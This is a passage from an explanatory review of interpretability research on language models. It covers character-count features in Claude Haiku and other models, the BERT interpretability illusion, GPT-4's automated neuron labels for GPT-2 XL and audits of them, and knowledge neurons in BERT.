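Haiku's heads do something similar on the more complicated curve. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's transformation, the similarity rises to nearly 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A single head isn't precise enough. For example, one gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates these cases.

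Later layers of the model represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate "break" from "continue". On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other position 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors happened because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

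### How a range of counts could look like an ending

Someone working only from top-activating examples could easily mislabel these features, though the researchers did not. In a text collection consisting mostly of emails wrapped at 60 characters, a feature that covers counts of 45 to 65 would be active only in the last quarter of each line, and every top example would have a newline a few words later. "End of line" would be a reasonable label, and it would predict the feature's activation well on more emails from the same collection. But in text wrapped at 100 characters, the feature would be active near the middle of the line and inactive at the end.

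Two other types of feature in Haiku would produce similar examples. Boundary features respond to the number of characters remaining in the line, whatever the next word is, while break predictors respond only if the next word is too long to fit. The table shows when each type should be active, assuming for illustration that the boundary feature covers the last 15 characters of a line.

| Line width | Characters so far | Characters needed for next word | Count feature (45–65) | Boundary feature | Break predictor |
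|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 9 | active | active | active |
| 60 | 55 | 4 | active | active | silent |
| 100 | 55 | 9 | active | silent | silent |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | silent | active | active |

A researcher can distinguish the count feature from the others by wrapping the same text at a new width. They would need to change the next word to distinguish a boundary feature from a break predictor. That word is not yet in the model's input, so the passage must make it predictable, as the atomic numbers do in the "tin" and "aluminum" prompts.

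The team's own experience suggests that the risk is real. They first saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and they couldn't tell how the features differed by reading the activating examples. The features' roles became clear only when the team tested them on text wrapped at controlled widths. One family fires after a line break and represents how much of the previous line was left unused. If eight characters were unused, the next word probably has at least eight letters, since a shorter one would have fitted. The researchers say it might be tempting to dismiss these as "newline" features.

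Some features also fit a label only partly. In a comparison of several dictionaries, the team found three features that were active at character counts of roughly 20 to 45. One was active at every line width, one was more active on wide lines, and one was more active near the line's limit. The label "end of line" would be wrong for the first feature but partly right for the third.

### Changing the count inside the model

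To test whether the model uses the character count, the researchers removed the directions that represent it from one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions increased the model's loss substantially only when the next token was a newline. This is good evidence that the model uses the count to break lines and for little else.

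They also replaced the count with a different one. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a new count c:

new activation = old activation − average at 42 + average at c

They did this in three adjacent early layers, at both "called" and the word before it. They set the count at the earlier word to six characters less than c so that the two counts stayed consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to control whether Haiku broke the line. In a similar experiment on the number of characters remaining, changing only two dimensions also controlled the newline prediction.

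These interventions support a claim about the ten features as a family, but they don't show what any one of them does alone. Removing just one might have little effect because its neighbours overlap with it.

By contrast, Dai and Fan's edits at the last token almost never changed the answer. This may be because the edits moved the activation along a straight line, which would be a poor way to edit a count that lies on a curve. But Dai and Fan also used different models and an explicit counting task, which is less common in ordinary text than line wrapping, so the shape of the representation may not be the main reason.

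### Character sequences that disrupt the count

The team also looked for text that would make the model miscount. The counting heads normally attend to the previous newline, but in some code they attended to the characters "@@" instead. Git diffs, which list changes to code, use "@@" as a delimiter, and there it can make sense to start counting from a point other than the newline.

The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The insertion caused the heads to attend to the "@@" as well as the newline, and it disrupted the model's newline prediction. To see whether any inserted characters would do this, they tried 180 pairs in the same positions. Most pairs had a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the most likely token. A few had a large effect, and most of those looked like code or delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs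 that drew more attention away from the usual positions tended to affect the prediction more.

The effect also appeared when the team asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter. If the part after "@@" was itself longer than the other text, Haiku chose the other text, as one would expect if it were measuring from the "@@".

Even "characters since the last newline" may therefore be a slightly inaccurate label. The heads seem to measure from whatever marks the start of a line, which in ordinary prose is nearly always a newline. Explicit counting can also depend on the separator. Dai and Fan found that one model could count up to 89 repetitions of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

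### The search in open models

In February 2026, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech looked for the same structure in models with publicly available weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one was due. Google's Gemma 2 models did so 71 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for GPT-2 models. Size did not explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 model reached 19.7 per cent while the smaller Pythia-410m reached 63.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that the training text matters more.

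Linear probes could recover the position in the line from most of the models, though less accurately than in Haiku. The best R² was 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.36 for GPT-2. The average activations again formed curves, and individual SAE features were active over limited ranges of positions. One Llama feature was most active at about 62 characters, and a Gemma feature at about 69. In each of the three models with SAEs, the twenty most position-sensitive features had peaks spread across almost the whole line.

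The T-Tech study supports the claim that other models also represent position with a family of features, but it doesn't establish that they count towards a target. Every line had the same maximum width of 150 characters, so a feature for "62 characters so far" would look the same as one for "88 characters to go". The Anthropic team could distinguish the two because they varied the width. The T-Tech study also reports no interventions, so it cannot show whether the models use these features to predict newlines.

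In the stronger models in the T-Tech study, the curve made one full turn about every 155 positions, which the researchers note is close to the line width. But any smooth curve that turned once over the positions they analysed would give a similar figure. Repeating the analysis with lines of 80 characters would better test whether the length of a turn depends on the line width.

### A countdown shared across tasks

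In July 2026, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen published stronger evidence of counting towards a target in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always produced the right length for targets below 11 words, and its median error was less than four words for targets of 24 words.

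To find where the model stored the target word count, the researchers used interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model is writing a 10-word sentence and has completed six words. The researchers replace the activation at the "-word" token, which follows the number in the prompt, with the one from the same prompt with a target of seven words. If that activation carries the target, the next word should now be the last, so "telescope", which can end the sentence, should become more likely. Copying had a large effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none after that, so later positions must read the target from this token by layer 18.

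Three attention heads in layer 18 produced noticeable output from the "-word" token. One was strongest early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly and was greatest just before the target length, whether the sentence was long or short. This pattern suggests that the third head helps to measure the distance to a target, though someone who saw only its strongest outputs might label it "end of sentence". However, the researchers identified the heads by the size of their outputs, and the interventions don't show how much each head contributes.

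The same mechanism appears to work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters) and had it predict where a third would end. They replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The text of the earlier strings had not changed, so this is direct evidence that the model predicts the ending from a stored target length.

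The geometry also resembled Haiku's. Stored lengths and current positions lay on similar curves, and for two of the three heads they matched best when the position equalled the stored length. This suggests that different models learn the same solution, but two of the three authors had also worked on the Haiku study and were looking for this structure.

Finally, the researchers searched ordinary text and chat transcripts for other places where the heads produced a countdown signal. They found it in haikus and near the ends of DNA sequences, SHA-256 hashes (which always have 64 characters), cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. This part of the study relied on strongly activating examples, which a language model summarised and the researchers selected by hand, so it has the weaknesses of any label based on such examples. The interventions covered only the sentence and random-string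 tasks. A similar test for tables would change the stored width of the earlier cells and check whether the model ends the next cell sooner.

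## BERT and GPT-2 neurons labelled from their strongest activations

The Haiku researchers needed text with controlled line widths to work out what their features responded to. Most labels are based on much less evidence, often just a short list of top-activating examples. Two older studies measured how misleading such lists can be. In 2021, researchers at Google found that a single neuron in the language model BERT could appear to have a different meaning in each text collection. In 2023, a group based mainly at Stanford checked automatic labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the highest-scoring labels often didn't match when the neuron fired.

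### One BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for neurons with clear meanings. BERT adds a special token to the start of every input, and researchers often use the final-layer vector at that token to represent the whole sentence. The team treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron. No nonlinear function acts on each number separately, as one does on each unit of a feedforward block, so there is less reason to expect each number to have a meaning of its own.

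The team ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Within each collection, the team sorted the sentences by a neuron's activation and read the top ten.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly included "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song 'King of the Hill'?" and similar questions about songs by Eric Clapton and Tears for Fears. From these examples alone, a researcher might have labelled the neuron "song titles" or "questions about what a song means".

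In the Wikipedia passages from the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described a planned football stadium, an air battle in 1940 and a record contract for the band Queen, and all three began with a date. A reasonable label would have been "historical events" or "sentences that begin with a date". In the novels, the printed examples described characters taking out an object: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat.

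The label "names" would fit all three lists for neuron 221, but without further testing it is just a fourth label based on top examples. All nine sentences printed for the neuron contain a proper name, but so do a great many other sentences in these collections, most of which are not in any top ten. A researcher could test the label by replacing "Johnny Cash" with "the singer" and checking whether the activation falls.

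### Patterns in random directions

To test whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern, meaning any property that several of the sentences shared. Some sets were the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. Others were the top ten for a random direction, which mixes all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, and the rest were picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not how the team had chosen them.

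| How the team chose the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 | 2 | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 | 6.89 |
| Picked at random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 | 11 | 5.05 |

Neurons did no better than random directions. Sharkey and colleagues warned that arbitrary directions also produce plausible descriptions, and this happened in at least this model. If four out of five arbitrary directions yield a pattern, finding one for a neuron is almost no evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit.

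Patterns were common within a single collection but seldom carried over to the others. Both annotators found a pattern in all fourteen neuron sets from the two Wikipedia collections, in three of five from Quora and in three of six from the novels. After grouping descriptions that meant the same thing, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. This average probably comes from few neurons, since the counts for the separate collections add up to 25, so each "neuron" in the table seems to be one neuron in one collection.

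A larger analysis, which needed no human judgement, gives a better idea of how much carries over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation, then checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest. Five numbers in random order would rise or fall steadily 2 times in 120, or 1.7 per cent of the time. The token frequencies did so for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs within a single collection, but for only 7 to 11 per cent in any two collections, 3 to 4 per cent in any three and 1.9 per cent in all four.

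That last figure is low, but it is higher than chance would produce. If a steady trend in one collection had no bearing on the others, multiplying the four single-collection rates would give about 0.5 per cent. Some of BERT's directions therefore track something stable across very different kinds of text, but a reader can't tell which ones from a list of ten sentences.

### Three causes of the illusion

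Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The Quora questions furthest in a given direction are therefore in a different region of the space from the furthest sentences in a novel, and may be unrelated to them. This explains why the patterns differ between collections, but it doesn't explain why patterns appear within each collection.

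The team explains that by *local semantic coherence*, meaning that BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The top ten sentences in any direction may be close neighbours, and so resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a town may all be on one street and look alike, though walking north does not generally lead to more houses of that kind.

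The paper distinguishes three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics, and a list of the ten sentences with the strongest activations can look the same in all three. If the concept is *global*, mathematical sentences become more common along some direction from any starting point. If it is *dataset-level*, this happens only within the region that one dataset occupies. If it is *local*, mathematical sentences form a cluster, but no direction leads to more of them.

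To test this explanation, the team measured how similar the top ten sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. They made a histogram of each set of similarities, h₁ and h₂, and calculated how much the two overlapped:

locality = Σ min(h₁, h₂) / Σ max(h₁, h₂)

Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with no overlap score 0. For example, if the counts in two bins are 6 and 4 for one histogram and 2 and 8 for the other, the score is (2 + 4) / (6 + 8), or about 0.43. The average score was 0.026 for directions in which the annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest. That difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), so closeness seems to contribute to the patterns. But both averages are far below 1, which makes it hard to accept the paper's stronger conclusion that the patterns come primarily from local geometry.

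A few odd sentences also dominated the lists. On Quora, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1 per cent of questions furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places. Those few questions would therefore have given several neurons the same label. However, the illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1 per cent of sentences, and even the most distant 10 per cent.

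The remaining cause is annotator error, since people can see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators varied widely in how many patterns they found, with one reporting 23 in 40 directions and another reporting 40 in 25. This may be partly because they judged different sets. The randomly picked sentences are better evidence. The two annotators disagreed on 11 of those 29 sets, and across their individual judgements they reported a pattern about a third of the time. So a researcher who labels neurons working alone should expect to find patterns fairly often in unrelated sentences. But annotator error cannot explain most of the patterns, because both annotators found a pattern in about 80 per cent of the top-ten sets and only 14 per cent of the random ones.

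*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect the neurons it studied. These are feedforward neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than BERT's. The paper took its examples from the Pile, a large text collection made up of many smaller ones, and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of these. That is a weak test, and the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe the same thing happens in two earlier layers of BERT, but they looked at those layers only informally.

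A more varied collection does not solve every problem with top examples. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which studied image models, found that a neuron could have several roles that its highest activations didn't reveal. Weaker activations often came from very different inputs than the strongest ones did. The paper also found that the highest activation range accounted for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, so a label based on that range might be accurate and still leave out most of what the neuron does.

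### Simulating a neuron from its label

Reading examples by hand is also slow. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the whole procedure with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They labelled all 307,200 feedforward neurons (48 layers of 6,400) in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team searched 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training data for those that activated each neuron most strongly. They gave GPT-4 the top five, with the activation listed beside each token, and asked for a short explanation.

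The new part was a way to score the explanation. Another copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, receives the explanation and some excerpts that were not used to write it, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if the explanation is no help.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample might contain hardly any activations to predict. The team therefore also calculated scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, using five of each for the published labels.

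A label could in principle score well because GPT-4 had hidden useful information in odd wording. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university class, report that the OpenAI team checked for this and found that people did prefer the explanations with higher scores. The notes also describe a second, more expensive test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs:

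ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations / change in output with average activation)

Each change is the average difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as setting the neuron to its average would. The team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute for this test.

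Even the ablation score would not detect a proxy. If a label names the wrong quantity, but that quantity correlates with the right one throughout the sampled text, the simulated activations will be nearly correct, so the output will hardly change.

Most labels did badly on either measure. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

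Lee and colleagues tried to improve the labels by presenting the examples more naturally, for instance as ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. This helped the weaker GPT-3.5, whose average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, no format was significantly better than the others on average, which suggests that a hard-to-read prompt was not the main reason for its poor labels.

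The OpenAI team acknowledged that its labels describe how a neuron's activation depends on the text, but don't explain the mechanism behind it or its effects on later computation. Even a label with a high score might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text because, as OpenAI put it, such labels are "simply describing a correlation". In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might "be incrementing a sentence counter".

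OpenAI raises the counter as a possibility but does not report finding one. The score might not help to show that such a neuron's label is wrong. In the invented example of the sentence counter, the wrong label, "sentence ending", had a correlation of 0.88 with the neuron's activation. A simulator that predicted the same value at every full stop would have put that neuron among the best-explained in GPT-2 XL.

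### Checking the best labels against new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the highest-scoring of these labels. They picked 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 (roughly 0.6 per cent of the total) that scored at least 0.8.

Their observational test takes a label literally. If a neuron's label is "days of the week", it should have an activation above zero on every day of the week and on nothing else. The label can fail in two ways:

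- In a *false positive*, the label covers a word but the neuron is silent on it.
- In a *false negative*, the neuron fires on a word that the label does not cover.

To look for false positives, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To look for false negatives, they searched a large text collection for words that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found that more than 95 per cent were valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

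On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the words their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50 per cent of the words on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, treating the label as the prediction and the neuron's firing as the outcome. The sentence-ending example used the two terms the other way round. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain real information.

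The "days of the week" neuron missed some days and fired on unrelated text. It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class "every Wednesday evening", but not on "Thursday" in "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery". It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The researchers noticed that it fired consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it missed did not follow "on". The neuron might track a grammatical context that days of the week share with websites. But it fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening", where there is no "on", so "words after 'on'" is not quite the right label either.

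A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" is a cleaner example of a proxy. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". If the label were correct, the neuron should not have fired on "drastic", "enormous" and "momentous", but it fired about as strongly on these as on the words for small things. It seems to respond to words that describe how large or important something is, at either end of the scale. Top examples would show this only if they happened to include words from both ends.

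Of the 100 labels with false negatives that the researchers read by hand, at least 6 involved opposites like these. In most of the others, the neuron fired on words that were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group. These look like polysemantic neurons, for which GPT-4 had described one meaning and missed the rest. So the audit is stronger evidence that labels based on top examples are incomplete than that they usually name a proxy. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting a neuron's activations into several groups and describing each one separately, which gave significantly higher correlations than a single description.

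### Why a high score missed these errors

Huang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the simulation score with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000", labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that label is wrong. But the score depends on just ten excerpts, and the error can appear only if one of them contains "2001". Suppose that one excerpt in a thousand does. The chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is:

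1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

If the top five excerpts contain only "2000", the label will almost always get a perfect score. On a test that draws equally on both years, the label would be right only half the time.

EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own tools for labelling features, describes the same problem with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would identify nearly all the text where the feature fires. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a member of their team, with finding a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were too broad. Later work, such as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), checks whether metrics for labels can reject labels that are too broad.

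The audit has some weaknesses too. It counts any activation above zero as firing, so a weak activation on an unrelated word lowers a label's result as much as a strong one would. A higher threshold would have been more lenient on GPT-4's labels, and arguably fairer, since GPT-4 had seen only the strongest excerpts. Huang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.1 between their F1 scores and the original simulation scores, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Every label in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would hide much of any relationship.

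### Swapping activations between prompts

The audit's second test checks whether GPT-2 XL *uses* a neuron to represent the concept in its label. Huang and colleagues explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is". When Y is 2023, a model that can do the task answers 2024. The researcher then repeats the run but sets one neuron to the activation it had when Y was 2000. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron does not control the year in this task.

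This is an interchange intervention, in which the altered run should generally produce the other prompt's answer. The researchers measured the percentage of prompt pairs for which it did.

The year prompt is only an illustration. The experiments used twelve tasks, two for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, expressions of time and plurals. In one task the model had to give the capital of a country, in another the past tense of a verb, and in a third a distance in miles converted to kilometres. For each task, the researchers made 256 pairs from prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. In the first half of the network, they swapped activations at the word that expressed the concept, and in the second half, at the last token of the prompt.

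They mostly swapped many neurons at once, starting with 1 per cent of the candidates and increasing to all of them, and compared three ways of deciding which to swap first:

1. By how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked each neuron to the concept.
2. By how strongly each neuron activated on words for the concept, compared with the other words in the test prompts.
3. At random.

Ranking neurons by their activations had by far the largest effect. On most tasks, ranking them by GPT-4's explanations was no better than choosing at random. The exception was numbers, where the explanations beat random choice but still had a much smaller effect than the activations. Ranking by activations has an advantage because it uses activations from the test prompts themselves. Even so, its success shows that some neurons matter much more than others for these tasks, and that GPT-4's labels mostly did not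 identify them.

This test gives weaker evidence against the best labels than the observational test does. About 1,700 neurons had scores of at least 0.8, an average of 35 per layer across all subjects. One per cent of a layer is 64 neurons, so even the smallest group probably included many less confident labels, unless the high-scoring ones were concentrated in that layer. The OpenAI team had also said that its labels did not describe effects on later computation, so the test refutes a reading that many people would give the labels, but not a claim the team had made.

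### Whether the neuron is the wrong unit

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected. They take this as a sign that individual neurons are the wrong unit to study. If the model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, changing one will do little, and other neurons may carry the same information.

The one-neuron test is also too strict for some labels. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every year and 0 on everything else, so that the label "years" is perfect. Copying its activation from the prompt with 2000 into the prompt with 2023 replaces 3 with 3, so the answer remains 2024 and the neuron fails. The test requires the activation to differ between years, but this neuron only signals to later layers that the word is a year. A fairer test would copy in the activation from a word that is not a year and check whether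 the model still treats 2023 as a year.

The results for groups of neurons support the idea that information is spread across many neurons. When Huang and colleagues swapped all the feedforward neurons, they found causal effects on every task. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons.

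The observational test gave a similar result. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict whether a word fitted a label from the activations of 1 to 16 neurons. They chose either neurons whose labels had similar meanings or random neurons from the layer. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Choice of neurons | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar labels | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
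| Random | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The label made a large difference when the probe used one neuron but almost none when it used sixteen. Much of the information about a concept was therefore available from neurons whose labels did not mention it. As with any probe, this does not show that the model uses the information.

The OpenAI team also looked for directions in layer 10 that were easier to explain than single neurons. They repeatedly wrote an explanation for a direction and then adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the procedure was designed to raise the score, so a high score is not independent evidence that the model uses these directions. Random directions in the BERT study also produced patterns just as readily as neurons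 did, which is another reason for caution.

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post about Google's Gemma-2-2B, makes a case for still studying single neurons. It selected neurons by their effects instead of their top examples, looking for those whose activation changed between two prompts and to which the model's answer was also sensitive. The author is reasonably confident that small sets of ordinary neurons can act as choke points for a decision, but less confident that this holds across tasks and models. Many of these neurons had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words, rather than clear subjects that a short label could name.

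The reply that neurons are the wrong unit is therefore a good answer to part of the causal test, but it doesn't answer the observational test. The label "days of the week" was a claim about when one particular neuron fires. Whether or not the model stores days of the week somewhere else, that neuron didn't fire on some of them and did fire on "Facebook".

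## Knowledge neurons: facts or word patterns

The GPT-2 labels came from the text that activated each neuron, and mostly failed to identify the neurons that mattered for a task. Researchers can instead start with a question, find the neurons that affect the model's answer, and label those neurons with the fact in the answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues did this with BERT in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They proposed that the model stores facts in its feedforward blocks and expresses each one through a few *knowledge neurons*.

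### Finding the neurons for one fact

Dai and colleagues write a fact as a triplet, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). BERT learned during training to fill in missing words, so they test whether it knows the fact with a prompt like "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their search has four steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words and leave out the answer. The team used an existing dataset with an average of 8.63 templates for each of 34 relations.
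2. For each prompt, score how much each feedforward neuron at the blank contributes to the probability of the correct answer.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score for that prompt.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that pass for more than about 70 per cent of the prompts.

The score uses *integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced to measure how much each input contributes to a network's output. Let a be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let P(n) be the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets that activation to n. The gradient P′(n) is the rate at which the probability changes at n.

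The gradient at a alone can be misleading. Suppose that a is 2, and that the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.7. The gradient at 2 is zero, even though removing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.2. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from 0 to a:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

In the example, the gradient is 0.2 for half the path and zero for the rest. Its average is 0.1, so the score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 evenly spaced points.

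The score in the example equals the loss from removing the neuron, and this is true in general. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the relevant property: integrated-gradient scores add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a baseline. Here only one activation changes, so its score is the whole difference:

score = P(a) − P(0)

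The second step is therefore equivalent to ablating each neuron separately. It selects neurons whose removal makes the correct answer less likely, whatever the reason.

The fourth step is meant to connect the neurons to the fact. Dai and colleagues expect neurons for syntax or particular words to vary with the wording of the prompt, while neurons for the fact stay the same. But the prompts for one fact have more in common than the fact. These all contain "Ireland" and are all completed by the name of a city, so a neuron that tracked either property could pass this step.

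The small number of neurons per fact also results partly from the settings. The team adjusted the 70 per cent threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five.

### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03 per cent, and doubling their activations increased it by 31.17 per cent. For comparison, the team chose other neurons by their activation alone. Setting those to zero reduced the probability by 1.47 per cent, and doubling their activations reduced it by 1.27 per cent.

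These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, which might still be the highest of any word. The suppression result is also unsurprising, because the search selected neurons whose removal lowers this same probability. Doubling is a more independent test, because the score covers only activations between zero and the normal value.

Dai and colleagues then checked whether the neurons responded to the same facts in ordinary web text. They collected sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and hid the second part. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on these sentences and 0.019 on sentences chosen only for mentioning the first part. However, the team hid random words in the comparison sentences, so the missing word was usually of a different kind. A neuron that responded whenever the missing word was a city could have produced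 much the same gap.

The example sentences are also ambiguous. The two that activated the Ireland neurons most called Dublin the "capital and largest city of Ireland", while the two that activated them least praised the city without using the word "capital". The team took this as evidence that the neurons respond to the fact, but neurons that tracked the word "capital" near "Ireland" would produce the same ranking.

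In another experiment, the researchers tried to change BERT's answers by editing the neurons' output weights, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction for 34.4 per cent of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But this edit promotes the new word whenever the neuron is active, whatever the neuron did before. Random neurons may have been nearly inactive on these prompts, so a better comparison would have been neurons about as active as the knowledge neurons.

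### Neurons for "this" and "those"

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). In "Carl cures ___ horses", choosing the correct word, "those" rather than "that", requires no fact about Carl or horses.

The search worked just as well for grammar. It selected one BERT neuron in layer 9 for every noun the researchers paired with "these" or "those", and never for nouns paired with "this" or "that". It selected another neuron, in layer 10, for 93 per cent of the pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of the pairs with "that". The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons, and the pattern of scores was about as consistent across prompts as for the facts.

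Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. The effect extended to words the search had not used, such as "several" and "every". According to Niu and colleagues, "this" became about four times as likely and "these" less than half as likely.

This evidence supports the label "plural", but suppressing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it appears more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. The result counts against the grammatical label, but it doesn't establish their alternative. "Scattered" also implies more than one thing, so suppressing a neuron that tracked that meaning would have a similar effect.

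Despite the large shifts, BERT still gave the correct word a higher probability than the incorrect one in 94.8 per cent of the original sentences after the edit, compared with all of them before. This is possible because the starting probabilities were far apart. If "those" starts out 100 times as likely as "that", the average shifts would still leave it about 13 times as likely. Niu and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation of edits to knowledge neurons for facts, in which the edits produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

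### Synonyms and reversed relations

Someone who came to believe that the philosopher Anaxagoras worked in linguistics would also call him a linguist. Niu and colleagues tested whether edited models were consistent in this way. They made these edits with ROME rather than by suppressing knowledge neurons. ROME is a related method that changes the weights of one feedforward block so that the model gives a new answer.

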